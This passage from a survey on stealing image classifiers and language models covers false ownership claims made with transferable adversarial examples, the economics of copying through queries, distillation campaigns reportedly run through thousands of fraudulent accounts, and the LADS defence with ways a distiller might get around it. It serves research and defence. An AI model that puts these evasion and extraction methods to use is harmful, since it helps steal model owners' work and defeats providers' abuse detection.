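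Measurements by Liu and colleagues also cast doubt on the test. On CIFAR-10, their independent models scored as high as 90.0% and their copies as low as 72.8%, so no threshold could have separated the two groups. Shared training data may explain part of the overlap, since dataset inference also flags models trained honestly on the same images.

Liu and colleagues focused mainly on dishonest accusers. Such an accuser trains several helper models and computes adversarial examples that fool all of them in the same way, instead of planting answers in a model. These examples often fool other people's models too. The accuser registers them as a watermark with a timestamp, waits for a competitor to release a model and then claims that the model is a copy. On CIFAR-10, computing the examples took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, plus 18 minutes to train each of the ten helper models.

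The next table shows the scores of an innocent CIFAR-10 model whose architecture and training data differed from the accuser's. The middle threshold is the average score of independent and copied models, and the last is the lowest score among the copies.

| Evidence | Innocent model's score | Middle threshold | Lowest score of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary watermark | 94.3% | 29.0% | 48.0% |
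| Entangled watermark | 69.3% | 32.9% | 64.0% |
| DAWN | 69.3% | 38.5% | 76.0% |
| Dataset inference | 100% | 81.4% | 72.8% |

The innocent model exceeded the middle threshold every time and would have been found innocent only under DAWN's last threshold. False claims also succeeded against Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, Rekognition. *FIT-Print* (2025) demonstrates similar false claims against fingerprints and proposes a targeted fingerprint that resists them. Fingerprints are revealing inputs that an owner finds after training instead of planting them.

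Developers can use adversarial training to make their own models harder to accuse. In one test by Liu and colleagues, this lowered the innocent model's score from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above the middle threshold for an ordinary watermark. It also reduced the model's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points.

A more promising safeguard is for the judge to train several independent models and reject any evidence that identifies all of them as copies. Liu and colleagues warn that an accuser could study those models by filing many claims, so the judge would have to limit claims or charge for them. DeepTracer similarly checks collages against an unmarked model when selecting them, but the owner runs this check, so it protects against honest mistakes but not a dishonest accuser.

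## What a copy costs and what it is worth

Someone who only wants a cheap classifier gains from copying one if the queries cost less than building an equally good model. Shafran and colleagues used the 2024 prices of two labelling services to calculate the most that the queries could cost for CIFAR-10 before copying stopped saving money. Labelling all 60,000 pictures would have cost about $2,000 at Google or $2,400 at Amazon, which charged 4 cents per picture. The pictures count as free because anyone can collect similar ones from the internet. Dividing $2,400 by the number of queries gives the break-even price per query. The last column shows the total cost at an assumed price of $1 per 1,000 queries.

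| Query budget | Break-even price per query | Bill at the assumed price |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (DiMEx, smallest budget) | $1.20 | $2 |
| 600,000 (BAM, Fashion-MNIST) | $0.004 | $600 |
| 20 million (DFME) | $0.00012 | $20,000 |

At a fiftieth of a cent per query, 600,000 queries would cost a quarter as much as the labels, and 20 million would cost eight times as much. Even this low price would make DFME more expensive than buying the labels for CIFAR-10.

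The break-even prices overstate what a query is worth to an attacker, because a copy is usually less accurate than a model trained on all the labels. In experiments by Shafran and colleagues, a model trained on 5,000 of the victim's training pictures reached 79.2% accuracy, and people would label that many for $200. BAM's copy reached 74.6% with about 800,000 queries, so each query would have to cost less than $0.00025 for copying to be cheaper than labelling. The networks differed, so the comparison is rough, but on these figures the acceptable price falls by a factor of more than ten.

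Extraction doesn't save much computing either, since the attacker still has to train a network. Training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images for 200 epochs means processing 10 million images, while DFME trains its substitute on about 14 million and also trains a generator. The owner's other expenses, such as finding a good architecture, are harder to estimate. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a study of how researchers design and evaluate extraction attacks, treat the full cost of creating a model as an open question.

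The calculation changes when labels require an expert. If a radiologist charged $5 per X-ray and the task needed 10,000 X-rays, labelling would cost $50,000, and 600,000 queries would cost the same at about 8 cents each. Shafran and colleagues accept that medical data may be an exception for this reason.

### The victim as a source of labels

They argue more broadly that much of a copy's accuracy comes from what the attacker already has. They gave attackers different shares of the victim's own training images and let them fill the rest of a fixed budget with other queries, such as CIFAR-100 photographs or random pixels. The additional queries improved the copy by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, but by at most 1.4% for one with half of them.

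Shafran and colleagues then asked why unrelated queries help. If a classifier's boundary is one straight line across the whole input space, an attacker can work out all of it from a few points anywhere on the line, but if it bends outside the region of realistic inputs, points out there don't help locate the boundary inside that region. To test this, they made the victim give false but consistent answers whenever its confidence was low. The unrelated queries then helped less, and some copies did worse than copies trained only on the attacker's own images.

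In a third experiment, the attacker trained on the victim's soft labels, its hard labels or the true labels. With enough images from the victim's domain, all three produced almost equally accurate models, and with 30% of the training images the models also learned at about the same speed. An attacker who has enough such images therefore gains only labels from the victim, and labels from another source may be cheaper. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the practical threat is often exaggerated.

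The experiments support this conclusion for attackers who have suitable images, but less well for those who don't. The altered victim is in effect a defence, similar to adaptive misinformation. It shows that attackers depend on informative outputs for unfamiliar inputs, but ordinary victims produce such outputs, which is why DFME works without photographs.

Human labels also can't replace the victim's labels when the queries are unrelated to the victim's task, as are most of the photographs that Knockoff Nets sends to a bird classifier. Shafran and colleagues found that soft labels have some advantage over hard ones for such queries.

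### Victims built on public models

An attacker may already have most of the victim model, because many owners start from a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on a huge collection of data and published, and adapt it to their own classes. Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, tested whether this makes a classifier easier to copy. Their attacker sent the victim 5,000 ImageNet photographs, received hard labels and trained only the last layer of ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer pre-trained on 14 million images. The victims were either vision transformers of this kind or ResNets pre-trained on 1.2 million images.

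The table shows CIFAR-10 victim models whose owners had also trained only the last layer. The final column gives the lowest possible agreement between two models, calculated from their accuracies.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Agreement | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.7% | 83.0% | 73.2% | 63.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.0% | 88.9% | 77.9% | 70.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.1% | 93.8% | 91.1% | 87.9% |
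| ViT-L/16 | 97.6% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 92.1% |

Raj and Varma suggest that the pre-trained layers of a vision transformer already separate the classes well, leaving little for the owner's last layer to do. An attacker with equally good pre-trained layers only has to copy the last layer, which for ViT-L/16 with ten classes contains about 10,000 of the network's 303 million parameters. If the attacker had exactly the same pre-trained layers and the interface returned precise soft labels, the last layer would be a logistic regression on features that the attacker can compute. The attacker could then recover it by solving equations, using roughly 1,000 queries. This method does not work with hard labels, which Raj and Varma used.

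However, the jump in agreement from 73.2% to 94.3% exaggerates the difference. Two models that are right 97.6% and 94.5% of the time must agree on at least 92.1% of inputs. Both ResNet copies were also more accurate than their victims, so much of their accuracy must have come from the attacker's own network, as Shafran and colleagues would expect. On a harder task with 67 kinds of indoor scene, agreement rose from 40.2% for the ResNet-18 victim to 60.5% for ViT-L/16. High accuracy alone can't explain the 60.5%, because the lowest possible agreement for ViT-L/16 was only 46.4%.

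The effect also depends on how the owner adapts the model. When the owners retrained every layer, agreement on CIFAR-10 was 90.9% to 94.0% for the ResNets and 91.1% to 94.0% for the vision transformers. A gap remained on the indoor scenes, where agreement was 41% to 49% for the ResNets and 54% to 56% for the transformers. An owner who trains only the last layer of a public model therefore has the most reason to worry.

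### Copies that serve other attacks

An attacker who wants to fool the victim model may value a copy for reasons other than its accuracy. Many methods of computing adversarial examples need a model's weights, and *ML-Doctor* (2021), a study of several attacks on machine-learning models, describes model stealing as a stepping stone to such examples. Wang and Luan (2026) add in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* that a copy can help an attacker reconstruct the victim's training data.

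Buying true labels serves this purpose less well, because they differ from the victim's answers wherever the victim is wrong. Shafran and colleagues measured only accuracy and excluded attacks that aim for agreement, so their argument doesn't establish what a copy is worth here.

The attacker could also skip the copy and search for adversarial examples by querying the victim directly, as GenAttack does. Suppose a direct search takes 1,000 queries per successful example and making a copy takes 800,000. The direct search is better for a handful of examples, but the copy takes fewer queries once the attacker needs more than 800. The copy also lets the attacker prepare each example in private, so the owner sees only the finished image.

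A cheaper alternative to both is to train a model without querying the victim. Adversarial examples often transfer between independently trained models, which makes false ownership claims possible. A copy is therefore worth only as much as its examples transfer better than an independent model's, and Biton Dor and Mirsky didn't include an independent model in their comparison. The digit experiments in the PRADA paper suggest that queries can improve transfer considerably, since examples aimed at a particular wrong class succeeded about six times as often at the end of the attack as near its start.

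### Why published scores rarely compare

Such questions are hard to answer by comparing figures from different papers. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted 47 papers on copying image classifiers by what the attacker knows. They distinguish four kinds of data (from the victim's own domain to none at all), three kinds of output, and two cases for the substitute's architecture (the same as the victim's or different), which gives 24 combinations. The most common combination has at most 11 papers, and a quarter of the combinations have none.

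Even papers in the same group can differ in important ways:

- **Pre-training.** Only 18 papers state whether the substitute started from pre-trained weights, and only seven do so for the victim.
- **Meaning of "data-free".** Some authors use the term when the attacker has no real images at all, others when the substitute trains on none.
- **Queries.** Some papers report the number at which the copy stopped improving, others a limit chosen in advance. An attack may need far fewer than its limit.
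- **Measures.** No single measure appears in all 47 papers. Among 12 that report transfer rates, the largest permitted change to a pixel ranges from 0.01 to 0.90, and larger changes fool a victim more easily whatever the quality of the copy.

The range of victims is narrow as well. CIFAR-10 appears in 38 papers and CIFAR-100 in only eight. None of the 47 papers includes an attack on a vision transformer, a gap that Raj and Varma's experiments begin to fill.

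Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that researchers state everything the attacker knows, including any pre-trained networks, and compare an attack only with others that assume the same knowledge. Papers should report the copy's accuracy, its agreement with the victim and the victim's own accuracy, and relate the number of queries to the size of the victim or its training set. Researchers should also test the attack with each component removed in turn, test it against defences and real services, and publish their code and negative results. The evidence on evolutionary attacks is incomplete by these standards because it includes no figures for agreement on ordinary test images.

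The query budgets may also be unrealistic. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of practitioners in which outsiders could not query most of the deployed models. Unlimited access was the second most common answer, but some models were limited to fewer than 1,000 queries, and some to fewer than 100. Data-free attacks typically need more than 100 queries for every image in the victim's training set, and Oliynyk and colleagues doubt that these attacks threaten complex tasks in practice.

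### Evidence from commercial services

Evidence of attacks on real classification services comes from researchers' demonstrations, such as the CloudLeak and Knockoff Nets attacks on commercial image services. The published tests of Black-Box Ripper and BAM used victim models that the researchers had set up themselves. These studies don't measure how often competitors or criminals copy classifiers.

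Reports of deliberate, large-scale copying concern language models, which return text instead of class probabilities. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training their models on answers from its Claude models. It reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The average of about 670 exchanges per account is low enough for many accounts to pass for ordinary customers. Anthropic bases the attribution on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, observations by other firms.

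In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), naming the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They put the scale at billions of tokens (words or parts of words) over millions of requests since at least late 2024. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained by distillation.

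China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and distillation a common industry practice, as Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report. The ministry also claimed that the US had extensively distilled Chinese models, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*

Anthropic published totals but not the underlying records, and it has a stake as a competitor and a supporter of export controls. The agencies' statement gives the allegations official support, but its total is too vague to check Anthropic's figures against. No independent confirmation of those figures had appeared by October 2026, so the campaigns remain allegations, though they are detailed and come from more than one accuser.

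### Giving many accounts the same randomness

Spreading queries over thousands of accounts defeats detectors that examine each customer separately. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence, LADS, that makes additional accounts less useful. A language model or image generator draws random numbers for each answer, so the same question can produce different answers. LADS controls only these random numbers and leaves the model unchanged.

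With LADS, the provider sorts questions into buckets by meaning and counts how often each account has asked something from each bucket. A secret rule uses the bucket and the count to set the random numbers that the model uses to generate its answer. Suppose three accounts each ask the same algebra question twice. Without LADS, the model would produce six independent solutions. With it, the three first requests share one set of random numbers and the three second requests share another, so the six requests yield only two different solutions. A customer with one account still gets two independent solutions and notices no difference.

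If K accounts send T requests each, the gap between a student model's performance on its training data and on new data normally shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$. If all the accounts receive the same T answers, the gap shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{T}$, which makes it about seven times as large with 50 accounts. For a service that answers different questions, Diao and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{NT}$, where N is the number of buckets the questions fall into, plus terms for the differences between questions in a bucket. This guarantees harm to the distiller only if there are far fewer buckets than accounts.

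Their image experiment didn't meet that condition, since it had 50 accounts and about 250 buckets, but LADS still worked. If each account spread its 20,000 requests evenly, it sent 80 to each bucket, so the million images came from only 20,000 different sets of random numbers. The student's images became much less realistic. Their FID, a standard measure of distance from real photographs, rose from 8.5 to 29.8. But when only 70% of the randomness was shared and 70% of requests went to the right bucket, the FID was 9.2, hardly worse than with no defence.

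For language models, the distiller collected answers to ten versions of each question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, distillation raised one student's accuracy from 43.6% to 73.4% without the LADS defence and to 62.7% with it. A second student's accuracy rose from 23.7% to 73.2% without LADS and to 60.1% with it. LADS removed about a third of the gain for the first student and a quarter for the second, so distillation was still well worth the effort.

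A distiller who knows about LADS can keep all similar questions in one account, where the answers stay independent. Diao and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the distiller would first have to work out the secret buckets. Asking fewer versions of each question would also leave the defence less to link.

LADS can't protect an ordinary image classifier, because the classifier uses no random numbers. It returns the same probabilities for the same picture, whichever account sends it, and an attacker using a method such as BAM sends a different picture each time. The owner can still charge for queries or require computing time for each one, as in the proof-of-work scheme. Both methods work best against attacks that need millions of queries.
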